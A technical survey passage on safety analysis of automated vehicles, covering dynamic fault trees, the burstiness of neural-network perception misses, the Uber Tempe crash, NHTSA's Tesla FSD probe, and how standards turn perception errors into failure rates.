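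The two studies can be reconciled because in both, most of the risk comes from single failures that cause harm directly. In Schmid's model these are undetected faults in the nominal channel. Each causes harm on its own, so there is no order of failures for a gate to misrepresent. Accordingly, in his sensitivity analysis, improving the nominal channel lowers the risk far more than improving the fallback, and the time spent on the fallback hardly matters.

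Schmid's static tree has its largest error at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the rate Ghadhab and colleagues assume for transient faults. Without his phases, the error can be much larger. Replacing the sequence enforcers with AND gates in the hand calculation for scenario V raises the failure probability from 0.060 to about 0.088.

Whether an error of 10% matters also depends on the purpose of the analysis. It is harmless if an engineer is checking a design that meets a limit by a wide margin, but it makes it harder to rank designs as close as II and III, whose failure rates differ by about 20%.

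Schmid explains that he avoided dynamic gates because the commercial program he used, Isograph's Reliability Workbench, requires the basic events to sit directly beneath them. This would have made his tree hard to read. He also considers Markov models too large and too laborious to maintain during development. That objection applies to Markov chains that engineers build by hand, as he did for his check. The BMW and RWTH software generates the chain from the tree and rebuilds it whenever the design changes.

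Like the BMW and RWTH study, the thesis covers how the car carries out a driving command but leaves out the safety analysis of the sensors that observe the surroundings. Schmid writes that a complete safety case would have to include these sensors, possibly together with learning algorithms, and would need an analysis based on driving scenarios.

### Vehicle studies since 2019

Few later studies apply dynamic fault trees to vehicles. One is *Modeling and Safety Analysis of Automated Vehicle Teleoperation with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Hasan, Volk and colleagues, 2025), which examines vehicles that people drive remotely in underground mines. Like the BMW study, which Volk also worked on, it uses a dynamic fault tree, probabilistic model checking, and measures for full, fail-operational and degraded modes. The system also depends on human operators and a wireless network, and failures can cascade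 between these and the on-board equipment. A lost radio connection often comes back by itself, so a tree that treats failures as permanent suits it less well than it suits a broken computer.

BMW's published safety work has also moved beyond hardware. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the company's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road but may ask them to take over. The framework covers performance limitations and insufficient specifications as well as hardware and software faults, and it uses Bayesian data analysis and statistical learning alongside traditional risk analysis.

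*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2019 comparison. It compares four architectures for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision. One has three voting channels, and the other three combine a main driving system with a monitor and a fallback in different ways. The paper models each architecture as a stochastic activity network, an extension of the Petri nets described earlier, rather than as a fault tree.

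Unlike the BMW and RWTH trees, their models distinguish a channel that falls silent from one that becomes erratic and issues unsafe commands, and a safe stop from an unsafe state. With three voting channels, two silent failures still leave a working channel in control, whereas Ghadhab and colleagues count any two failed paths as a loss of guidance. But if two erratic channels agree, the voter accepts their unsafe command. A fixed share of failures has a common cause and affects two or more complex units at once, even when they run on separate hardware.

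Drago and colleagues also model disagreement between healthy channels. Their three channels run different software, so they can plan different trajectories for the same road even when nothing has failed, and the voter may then find no majority. This is closer to a perception error than anything in the 2019 trees, but it occurs at a constant rate, whatever the road looks like. The model also doesn't let the channels agree again a moment later. Instead, the car attempts an emergency manoeuvre stored in advance, and the model ends in a safe stop or an unsafe state.

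## How do the failures of learned perception unfold in time?

Once developers have fixed a trained detector's parameters, the same camera frame always produces the same list of objects, with the same misses, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors. Its errors therefore depend on the frames it receives, whereas a constant error rate, such as the one Drago and colleagues assign to disagreements between healthy channels, implies that an error is equally likely on any stretch of road.

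Engineers still use a miss rate because nobody knows in advance which frames a car will encounter. A 10% miss rate for pedestrians means that 10% of the frames in some collection of drives are ones the detector gets wrong every time. The same network would have a different miss rate on a collection with more night driving. Replaying one drive a thousand times produces only one distinct result, so repeating a test adds less evidence than it does for hardware, where testing a thousand capacitors produces a thousand results.

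Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as

$$\mathcal{OM} = \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of objects present, $\mathcal{OM}$ is the object map that perception passes to the planning software, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the error. The error depends on an object's distance, which sensors cover its position, light and weather, and the object itself, since a dark surface, for example, returns little laser light. Control engineers still use this scheme. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes only the statistics of the error, not the network that produces it.

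### From single frames to years

A car travelling at 40 km/h with a camera that records 20 frames a second moves 56 centimetres between frames. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead appears about 2% larger in the next frame, and the sun is in almost the same position. A detector that misses her in one frame will therefore probably miss her in the next, so misses come in bursts.

Detectors can give different results on very similar frames. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) observed in *Failing to Learn* that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved. They also found that a detector could find an object in one image from a stereo camera and miss it in the other. A detector reports an object only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold, so when the score is close to the threshold, a few changed pixels can flip the result.

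Errors also vary over much longer periods. The durations in this table are only rough:

| Time scale | Duration | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | One frame or a few | Details of almost identical images | A score hovers around the threshold |
| Burst | Tenths of a second to several seconds | The object's distance, posture and background | A pedestrian passes in front of a dark hedge |
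| Condition | Minutes to hours | Light, weather or type of road | Low sun, fog |
| Drift | Months to years, or overnight after an update | The surroundings, or the network itself | New kinds of vehicle, a retrained network |

Ramanagopal and colleagues used flicker to find misses in unlabelled recordings. A tracker, a program that follows each object from frame to frame, estimates where a previously detected car should be now. If the detector reports nothing there, the location becomes a candidate miss, and a classifier separates real misses from tracker errors. On real driving images from the KITTI dataset, the best version reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 means every real miss ranks above every false candidate.

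This method can't find a car that the detector misses in every frame, because the tracker never starts following it. Such misses do happen. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* that inadequate training can make a network miss a whole type of object. The network then misses the object for the entire encounter, and misses the next object of that type too.

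### A two-state model of misses

Piazzoni and colleagues model bursts with a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed. Two numbers define the chain. The *steady-state probability* is the long-run share of time the object spends in a state, and the *mean sojourn time* is the average time it stays in a state before leaving.

The same model is easy to write frame by frame. Let r be the probability that another miss follows a miss, and s the probability that a miss follows a detection. The long-run miss rate m and the mean burst length L, in frames, are then

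$$m = \frac{s}{s + (1-r)}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Suppose that m = 0.1 and r = 0.9. An average burst then lasts ten frames, and s is 1/90, so the detector holds an object for 90 frames on average before losing it. If frames were independent, r would equal m, and a burst would last only 1.1 frames on average. The detector misses 10% of frames in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy score would be the same.

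Piazzoni and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by connecting a driving simulator to Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program. The simulated vehicle had to approach a car travelling at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second and follow it to a red light. The researchers bypassed Apollo's perception and gave it the true list of objects, from which their model removed that car some of the time. They varied the steady-state probability from 0 to 1 and the mean duration up to ten seconds, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

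Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but a higher share brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the vehicle could avoid a collision even when it detected the other car in relatively few frames.

The 75% threshold probably doesn't carry over to other vehicles, because Piazzoni and colleagues chose the error parameters by hand instead of fitting them to a real detector. Apollo also had weaknesses of its own, and in a test with a pedestrian standing in the road, it failed even with little or no perception error. The importance of gap length is more likely to hold generally, since any driving program that stores recent detections can compensate for a short gap.

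The model assumes that a burst's chance of ending does not depend on how long it has lasted, just as a constant failure rate assumes that a part's chance of failing does not depend on its age. It also uses the same two numbers in fog and in clear weather, unless the engineer estimates a separate pair for each condition, as Piazzoni and colleagues suggest for day and night.

### Fourteen misses in a row

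Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a vehicle that meets a stopped car in its lane. Their calculation assumes a speed of 40 km/h and ten camera frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The vehicle covers less than 16 metres in those 14 frames. (With this tracker, the earlier example of a pedestrian lost for eight frames would have ended just in time.)

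Take the miss rate of 10% again. If frames are independent, the probability that 14 particular frames are all misses is $0.1^{14} = 10^{-14}$. At ten frames a second, that means one such run in about 300,000 years of looking at stopped cars. In the two-state model, the first frame is a miss with probability 0.1, and each of the next 13 is a miss with probability r:

$$P(14 \text{ misses}) = m\,r^{13} = 0.1 \times 0.9^{13} \approx 0.025$$

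The result depends heavily on r, although the miss rate is the same in every row:

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Mean burst | Probability of 14 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent frames) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.000012 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.0055 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 0.051 |

A faster camera wouldn't solve the problem. At twenty frames a second, the same 1.4 seconds contain 28 frames, and if misses were independent, the probability of missing all 28 would fall to 10⁻²⁸. But the frames are now closer together and more alike. If an average burst still lasts one second, r rises to 0.95, and the probability is again 0.025.

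Conditions such as glare can produce long runs of misses even if no miss makes the next one more likely. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames in normal light and 55% in glare, frames are independent within each condition, and a tenth of all driving takes place in glare. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of 14 misses in a row is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from driving in glare. That is more than two billion times the probability if all frames were independent.

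Salvi and colleagues avoid the question of how many frames in a row a detector misses a car by assuming, in their safety case, that any single miss of a relevant car causes a crash. They tested the public detector YOLOv5x6 on road images from the BDD100K dataset and estimated its rate of such misses at 23%, including an allowance for sampling error. With a stopped car every 500 metres, their assumption gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 per hour of driving. The assumption is conservative, as they say. If a crash required 14 independent misses instead, the probability would fall from 23% to about one in a billion for each stopped car. The true probability lies somewhere between these figures, but separate images can't narrow the range because they don't show how long a miss lasts.

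The same study also shows how hard it is to identify dangerous conditions. An algorithm sorted the images into ten groups by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, and learned for each group whether the detector was reliable. It marked two groups as unreliable: very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and some images of city streets on overcast days. It marked a group with snowy city streets by day as reliable. But when Salvi and colleagues used the grouping as a monitor on new images, it caught none of the hazardous misses, so the grouping itself is open to doubt.

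### How long do real misses last?

Few recent studies directly report how long ordinary misses last in seconds. *Following the Flow* (2026) measures the longest run of consecutive misses for each target, but its targets are small objects captured by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. It also divides each run by the time the target was present, so it reports fractions of that time instead of durations.

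*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) measures a related error: the time between when a roadwork-recognition system issues its advisory and when it should have done so. The median error was 39 frames (1.3 seconds), and the mean was 81 frames (2.7 seconds). Some advisories were early rather than late, and people can disagree about where a work zone begins. Still, if the errors followed the memoryless pattern of the two-state model, a mean of 81 frames would go with a median of about 56. The lower observed median indicates many short errors and a few very long ones. If misses follow the same pattern, the long ones are the most dangerous.

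*TRIM (2026)* describes a monitor for an object detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The monitor checks the detector's internal activations for signs that the detector is missing an object or soon will. On the nuScenes driving dataset, a monitor that used a sequence of frames did better than an otherwise identical one that used a single frame. This is indirect evidence that misses build up and persist, although using several frames could also help by averaging out noise.

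A gap can be dangerous even if it is much shorter than 14 frames. In the motorway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The effect of a miss can also outlast the miss. These collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The tests used deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often such gaps arise naturally.

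Bursts also complicate counting. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2025)* counts each run of positive frames as one event, because a single hazardous situation produces several in a row. In the example with r = 0.9, 2.5% of all 14-frame windows contain only misses, but these windows overlap. A new burst of at least 14 missed frames begins about once every 39 seconds while a stopped car is in view. Counting events also takes a lot of data. The paper's 50 minutes of validation driving were too few to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour.

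### When the network or the world changes

The network's miss rate can rise between updates, even though its parameters stay fixed and nothing in the car has aged, because its surroundings change. For example, a city may build new junctions, or delivery robots may appear on pavements that had none when the developers collected their training data. Ramanagopal and colleagues list the gradual change of places among the reasons for checking a detector continuously.

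An update changes the learned function itself. Retraining may fix missed detections against low sun but introduce new ones elsewhere, so the new version can fail on a frame that the old one handled correctly, which developers call a regression. Salvi and colleagues warn that runtime monitors must also allow for retraining, because a monitor built around one version's errors may not suit the next. An update can give an entire fleet the same new weakness within days, whereas hardware wears out separately in each car.

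### The crash in Tempe

Perception can also fail without missing an object. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until it happened. The system initially classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist.

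The changing classifications mattered because the software normally predicted an object's movement by combining its earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. When the class changed, the software no longer considered the earlier positions. If it newly classified an object in a traffic lane as a bicycle, it could assign the object the goal of riding along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and assumed that they would stay where they were. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from her observed speed and only while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian.

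The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the pedestrian. It would have needed about 29 metres to stop under the hardest braking the software allowed. But the system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, as designed, because Uber was worried about emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The system relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone.

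The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so no basic event in a hardware fault tree would have occurred. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it.

Piazzoni and colleagues imitated this failure in their simulator. Their model detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability the tracker lost her and treated her as a new object. As that probability approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed and didn't brake. Frequent interruptions were dangerous in this test, whereas in the car-following tests the vehicle coped better with frequent short gaps than with rare long ones. A car directly ahead is in the way whatever its estimated speed, but the software recognizes a pedestrian at the roadside as a hazard only if it can tell where she is going.

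### The investigation into Tesla's system

Failures on the longer time scales are central to a US investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency is examining whether the system detects when glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver in time.

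On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not warn that its cameras were impaired until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, the agency was checking whether six further crashes were connected.

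The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this kind of analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It has not led to a publicly known recall so far. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests to Tesla, with answers due by 12 August.

In several of its requests, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. NHTSA also asks for comparisons between software versions and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term used often in the company's internal documents. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if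 it had been installed at the time.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about changes that reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. A higher detection threshold prevents some unnecessary braking but makes the system miss more real objects. NHTSA handled complaints about unexpected braking in a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas, which it closed on the same day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

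## Can a perception error be given a probability or a failure rate?

A quantified fault tree needs a probability or failure rate for every basic event. Civil aviation has traditionally supplied these only for hardware, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes. Aviation's guidelines for software and programmable chips deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure would be. A higher level requires more rigorous development and checking.

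The reasoning is that a design error isn't random. A capacitor fails at some unpredictable moment, but a programming error is in every copy of the software from the start, and the same input triggers it every time. Once developers find the error, they can remove it. The German car industry's guide takes a similar view of software when it recommends fault trees without probabilities.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, agrees that a trained network is deterministic but argues that it has a failure probability anyway. Adding up the frequencies of the inputs that the network gets wrong gives its long-run share of wrong answers:

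$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network f gives the wrong output for x and 0 otherwise.

The same sum arguably works for any program with a bug, so the better reason for giving a number to a detector but not to other software is practical. Werling and colleagues point out that under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they find, which no team can do for perception. If the requirement is to locate pedestrians within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, enough testing will always turn up violations. Developers can count these remaining errors, whereas a bug that remains in an ordinary program after testing is usually one that nobody has seen.

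The probability or rate of a perception error depends on the surroundings as well as the network. Pai accepts that this value can drift as the inputs change, and limits its use to periods when the input distribution is stable.

Fault trees can already include events with a fixed probability, which doesn't grow with time. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* gives the sensors and valves of an industrial safety system failure rates, but it gives the logic solver a fixed probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

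### A detector for runway signs

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each frame. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. (For catastrophic failures in aviation, the rate must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, according to Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*.)

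An earlier safety assessment of the same system allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai adopts half that figure, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, as the objective.

The system examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each frame is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

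$$P(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

As Pai points out, this is the formula for a voting gate with 12 inputs. A miss probability of about 0.124 would just meet the objective. Pai requires no more than 0.1 per frame, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective's limit.

The system has to recognise a sign from up to 85 metres away while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots. After allowing three seconds for the pilot to react and enough distance to brake, about 1.2 seconds remain for all 12 frames. The aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between frames, so the frames are probably not independent, and misses are likely to come in bursts here too.

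Every row of the table has a miss probability of 0.1 per frame, and the rows differ only in how the misses are grouped. The two middle rows use the two-state burst model from the previous section.

| How the misses occur | Probability that the system fails to confirm a sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| In bursts averaging 2 frames | 0.011 | About 50 times |
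| In bursts averaging 10 frames | 0.081 | About 400 times |
| In all 12 frames or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

Even very short bursts violate the objective. The margin between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ allows the network to miss the sign in every frame on only about one approach in 6,700.

The independence assumption can make almost any target look easy to meet. If the target were one failure in a billion signs, the formula would allow a miss probability as high as 0.02 per frame.

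### Can a model set a requirement that it can't verify?

Pai admits that the frames form a correlated series and that the binomial model's condition of independence "is not met". Pai argues that this doesn't invalidate the requirements, because they were derived mathematically from the objective and so meet it "by construction". Pai also uses the model only to specify what the detector must achieve. Engineers still have to test the finished detector on real, correlated sequences to verify that it meets the requirements.

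The part about verification is sound. Pai's requirements include the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a whole approach as well as the limit of 0.1 per frame. A test on complete approaches would quickly expose a detector that misses one sign in ten throughout the approach. The objective is mild enough for such a test to be feasible, since about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would demonstrate with 95% confidence that the objective is met.

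The claim about construction fails because the derivation assumes the independence that Pai has just given up. As the last row of the table shows, a detector can satisfy the limit of 0.1 per frame and still exceed the objective by a factor of 500. Meeting the limit isn't necessary either. A detector that missed every third frame would violate it badly, yet would find the sign in eight of 12 frames and confirm it every time.

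Pai also argues that random errors lie between the ideal case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. Pai concludes from this that requirements based on random errors represent the tolerable worst case. But if consistent errors are worse than random ones, a requirement derived from random errors can't cover them.

A team could train a network until it met the frame limit and discover only at verification that the network was useless for the purpose. Correlation between frames also makes the test data less informative. Pai calculates that a team needs at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the error rate to within 0.012. If the team took them as complete 12-frame sequences, it would have about 2,200 approaches. With nearly identical frames in each, the data would be closer to 2,200 independent samples than to 26,393.

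Pai is right that a perception error can have a probability, but assigns it to the wrong event. The fault tree requires the probability that the system fails to confirm a sign during a whole approach. Engineers can estimate this directly by counting how many approaches end without a confirmation, so they don't need to assume anything about single frames.

### A tree that gives perception 46 FIT

A recent automotive fault tree assigns failure rates to perception errors instead. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, take a collision as the top event and allow it a total of 100 FIT, the ISO 26262 target for ASIL B. The standard sets that target for random hardware failures, and Dai and Kantarci say they apply it to the whole system only "notionally". Their static tree has 29 basic events, including broken sensors, misclassified objects, bad weather and cyberattacks.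 They convert it into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and their conditional probabilities, to find how much each event contributes to a collision.

Perception contributes the most, at 46.06 FIT, followed by external factors (18.93), decision-making (18.85) and motion control (16.16). Dai and Kantarci conclude that developers should concentrate on perception, especially on missed and misclassified objects.

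But Dai and Kantarci assigned the rates randomly, subject to the total of 100 FIT, rather than deriving them from observed errors. In their tree, 18 basic events can each cause a collision alone, and eight of these belong to perception. If the 18 events share 100 FIT about equally, those eight receive about 44 FIT, so the result of 46.06 is close to what one would expect from the number of events alone. Without any change to the car, merging the eight perception events into one would have left 11 single causes and reduced perception's expected share to about 9%.

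The confidence intervals don't help, because they come from repeating a calculation with random inputs, which can't measure how often a detector errs. The tree is still useful as a list of ways perception can cause a collision. Its figures could also serve as a provisional budget, and Dai and Kantarci describe them as target rates for designers.

These rates are hard to use as a budget, though. The tree allots 6.46 FIT to failing to detect an existing object, or one such failure in about 155 million hours. A perception team that tests its detector on recorded encounters with pedestrians measures the share of encounters in which the detector misses the pedestrian. The team can't tell whether it has met the target unless it also knows how many encounters occur per hour of driving.

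### From errors per encounter to failures per hour

Failing to detect a pedestrian requires a pedestrian. On an empty road, a detector with a terrible miss rate causes no missed pedestrians at all, whereas a processor can burn out anywhere. Werling and colleagues accordingly distinguish two kinds of risk. In what they call *discrete mode*, a brief situation demands a reaction, such as a slower car cutting in. The hazardous behaviour then has a probability per occasion, and its frequency is

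$$\lambda_{\text{hazard}} = \lambda_{\text{encounter}} \times p_{\text{miss}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{encounter}}$ is the number of such occasions per hour. In *continuous mode*, the car handles a lasting situation, such as following a truck, and can go wrong at any moment. Here a rate per hour is the natural measure, and the analyst multiplies it by the share of driving time spent in that situation.

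Suppose a detector overlooks a pedestrian who steps into the car's path, for long enough to matter, in one encounter out of 10,000. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Where the car drives | Encounters | Missed encounters per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | One per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| Country roads | One per 100 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| Motorway | One per 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

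The detector's failure rate would match the ASIL D figure for hardware on the motorway and be ten thousand times that figure in the city. Likewise, Dai and Kantarci's 6.46 FIT corresponds to a miss probability of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter on the country roads and 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ in the city.

Not every missed encounter causes harm, so Werling and colleagues also multiply by the probability of a collision and then by the probability of an injury. In one of their examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a traffic jam, which they estimate happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the system never reacts and the car always collides, a one-in-ten chance of severe injury reduces the risk to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept without adding any protection.

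The conversion also shows how a perception error fits into a fault tree. *Basic Computations* gives a fixed-probability event a failure frequency of zero, because the event has a probability of being present but no moment at which it begins. A tree built only from such events therefore has a failure frequency of zero too. To get a nonzero frequency, the engineer has to add "pedestrian steps into the path" as an event with a rate and join it to the missed detection with an AND gate. The frequency of the hazard is then the rate of these encounters multiplied by the probability of a miss.

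This product behaves like the constant failure rate of a hardware part if encounters arrive independently at a constant rate and the detector misses each one with the same probability, regardless of the others. Missed encounters then also arrive at a constant rate, and the exponential formula is exact. Neither condition is safe to assume. Outside a school, for example, pedestrians arrive in groups, and if low sun hides the first, it may well hide the second.

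The industrial standard IEC 61508 has separate scales for the two measures. Its strictest level allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At each level the two ranges differ by a factor of 10,000, and a year has 8,760 hours, so they describe roughly the same risk for a system that faces about one demand a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. Werling and colleagues note that IEC 61508 uses the hourly scale for systems with more frequent demands. A pedestrian detector in a city is clearly such a system, and even an excellent miss probability per demand may give it far too many failures per hour.

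Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, makes a similar conversion by distance for stop signs. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs the car is expected to pass in that distance, which gives a permissible miss probability per sign. Hawkins then considers the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections needed for a safe response, and arrives at a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres.

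That last step has the same problem as Pai's. A detector that missed one stop sign in 20 entirely and detected the rest in every frame would meet the 95% requirement, provided each sign appeared in the same number of frames.

### How much data does each number need?

For a probability per encounter, Werling and colleagues recommend adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials:

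$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_f + 1}{n + 2}$$

Under this method, a sensor that misses nothing in 1,000 staged encounters has an estimated miss probability of about 0.001 instead of zero. The estimated failure rate per hour is the number of failures plus one, divided by the hours observed. After 2,000 hours of driving without a failure in lane detection, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 500,000 FIT. An estimate of 10 FIT would require 100 million hours without a failure.

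A probability per encounter is much easier to establish than a failure rate, because engineers can stage encounters on a test track or select them from recordings instead of waiting for them to happen. The frequency of encounters can come from a separate source, such as data from cars already on the road. Estimating the two separately works only if the staged encounters resemble the real ones, so Werling and colleagues draw their test conditions at random from a distribution fitted to such fleet data.

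### When the rate follows the weather

The numbers so far have been constant. The phase-type stages described earlier can handle a rate that changes with age, and Werling and colleagues suggest a Poisson process with a changing rate for ageing sensors. Neither method is meant for glare, which comes and goes.

Suppose a detector overlooks 10⁻⁶ pedestrians per hour in ordinary light and 10⁻⁴ in glare, and glare is present for 5% of driving time. The average is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This average is enough to calculate the probability that the car will overlook at least one pedestrian in 10,000 hours, which is 0.058. The order of hours with and without glare does not affect this probability.

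Using an average rate does matter if the analyst wants the risk for a particular hour. If a car has just lost its backup channel and needs another hour to reach home, a tree with the average rate gives the same risk from a missed pedestrian at noon as it does when the car is driving into the setting sun. In glare the true risk is about 17 times higher than the tree's figure, and in ordinary light it is about six times lower. The BMW and RWTH study's most useful results were for the risk during the hour after the car degrades.

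A standard dynamic fault tree can change a basic event's rate only by activating the event, and activation cannot be reversed. If an engineer used activation to model glare, the first low sun would trigger the higher rate, which would then last for the rest of the car's life. If the first glare came after 100 hours, the probability of overlooking at least one pedestrian within 10,000 hours would be 0.63 instead of 0.058.

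This limit comes from the gates. A Markov chain can switch repeatedly between "clear" and "glare", with a different failure rate in each state, but an engineer cannot represent this with the usual gates.

One way around it is to build a separate tree for each condition and weight the results by how often the condition occurs. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) expresses the principle as

$$P(\text{hazardous behaviour and scenario}) = P(\text{hazardous behaviour} \mid \text{scenario})\;P(\text{scenario})$$

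This works well if the light and weather stay the same throughout the analysis period, such as a short trip. It can't represent a car that loses one channel in fog and meets its next difficulty in sunshine, because each tree covers only one kind of weather.

A developer can also try to make a limit on errors hold in any mix of conditions. Hawkins requires the detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across ranges of rain, fog, glare and lighting. A detector that meets the same error limit in every condition also meets it on average, however often each condition occurs. In Hawkins's illustration, however, the chosen network reaches the required score only up to a moderate level of simulated haze. Beyond that, the car would need another safeguard or would have to stop driving itself. Werling and colleagues give the example of a traffic-jam system that doesn't operate in rain,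 so the rainy part of the distribution doesn't have to be modelled.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, allows numerical targets. Manufacturers define an *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and then a *validation target*, a value they use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. They choose the criterion themselves, and the standard lists several accepted principles, such as a positive risk balance, which requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes.

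An annex gives a worked example of an emergency braking system that may brake for no reason. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*. Unintended braking must not be more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them. The manufacturer must then show through test driving that unintended braking is at least as rare.

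The annex assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, which means they are independent and their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. On that assumption, a fleet that drives three times the target average distance between events without having one has demonstrated the target with about 95% confidence. But perception errors may not be independent. A car that mistakes the shadow of a particular bridge for an obstacle may brake there every time it passes. A test fleet that uses that road daily will record the same weakness repeatedly, while a fleet that uses another road won't record it at all.

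Putze and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, found that ISO 21448 lacks some of the definitions needed for a calculation. The standard treats the "occurrence" of triggering conditions as a factor in risk, but describes it only in a note, as the probability of encountering them during operation. Putze and colleagues propose making that note the formal definition. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines *hazardous behaviour*, although several other definitions depend on it.

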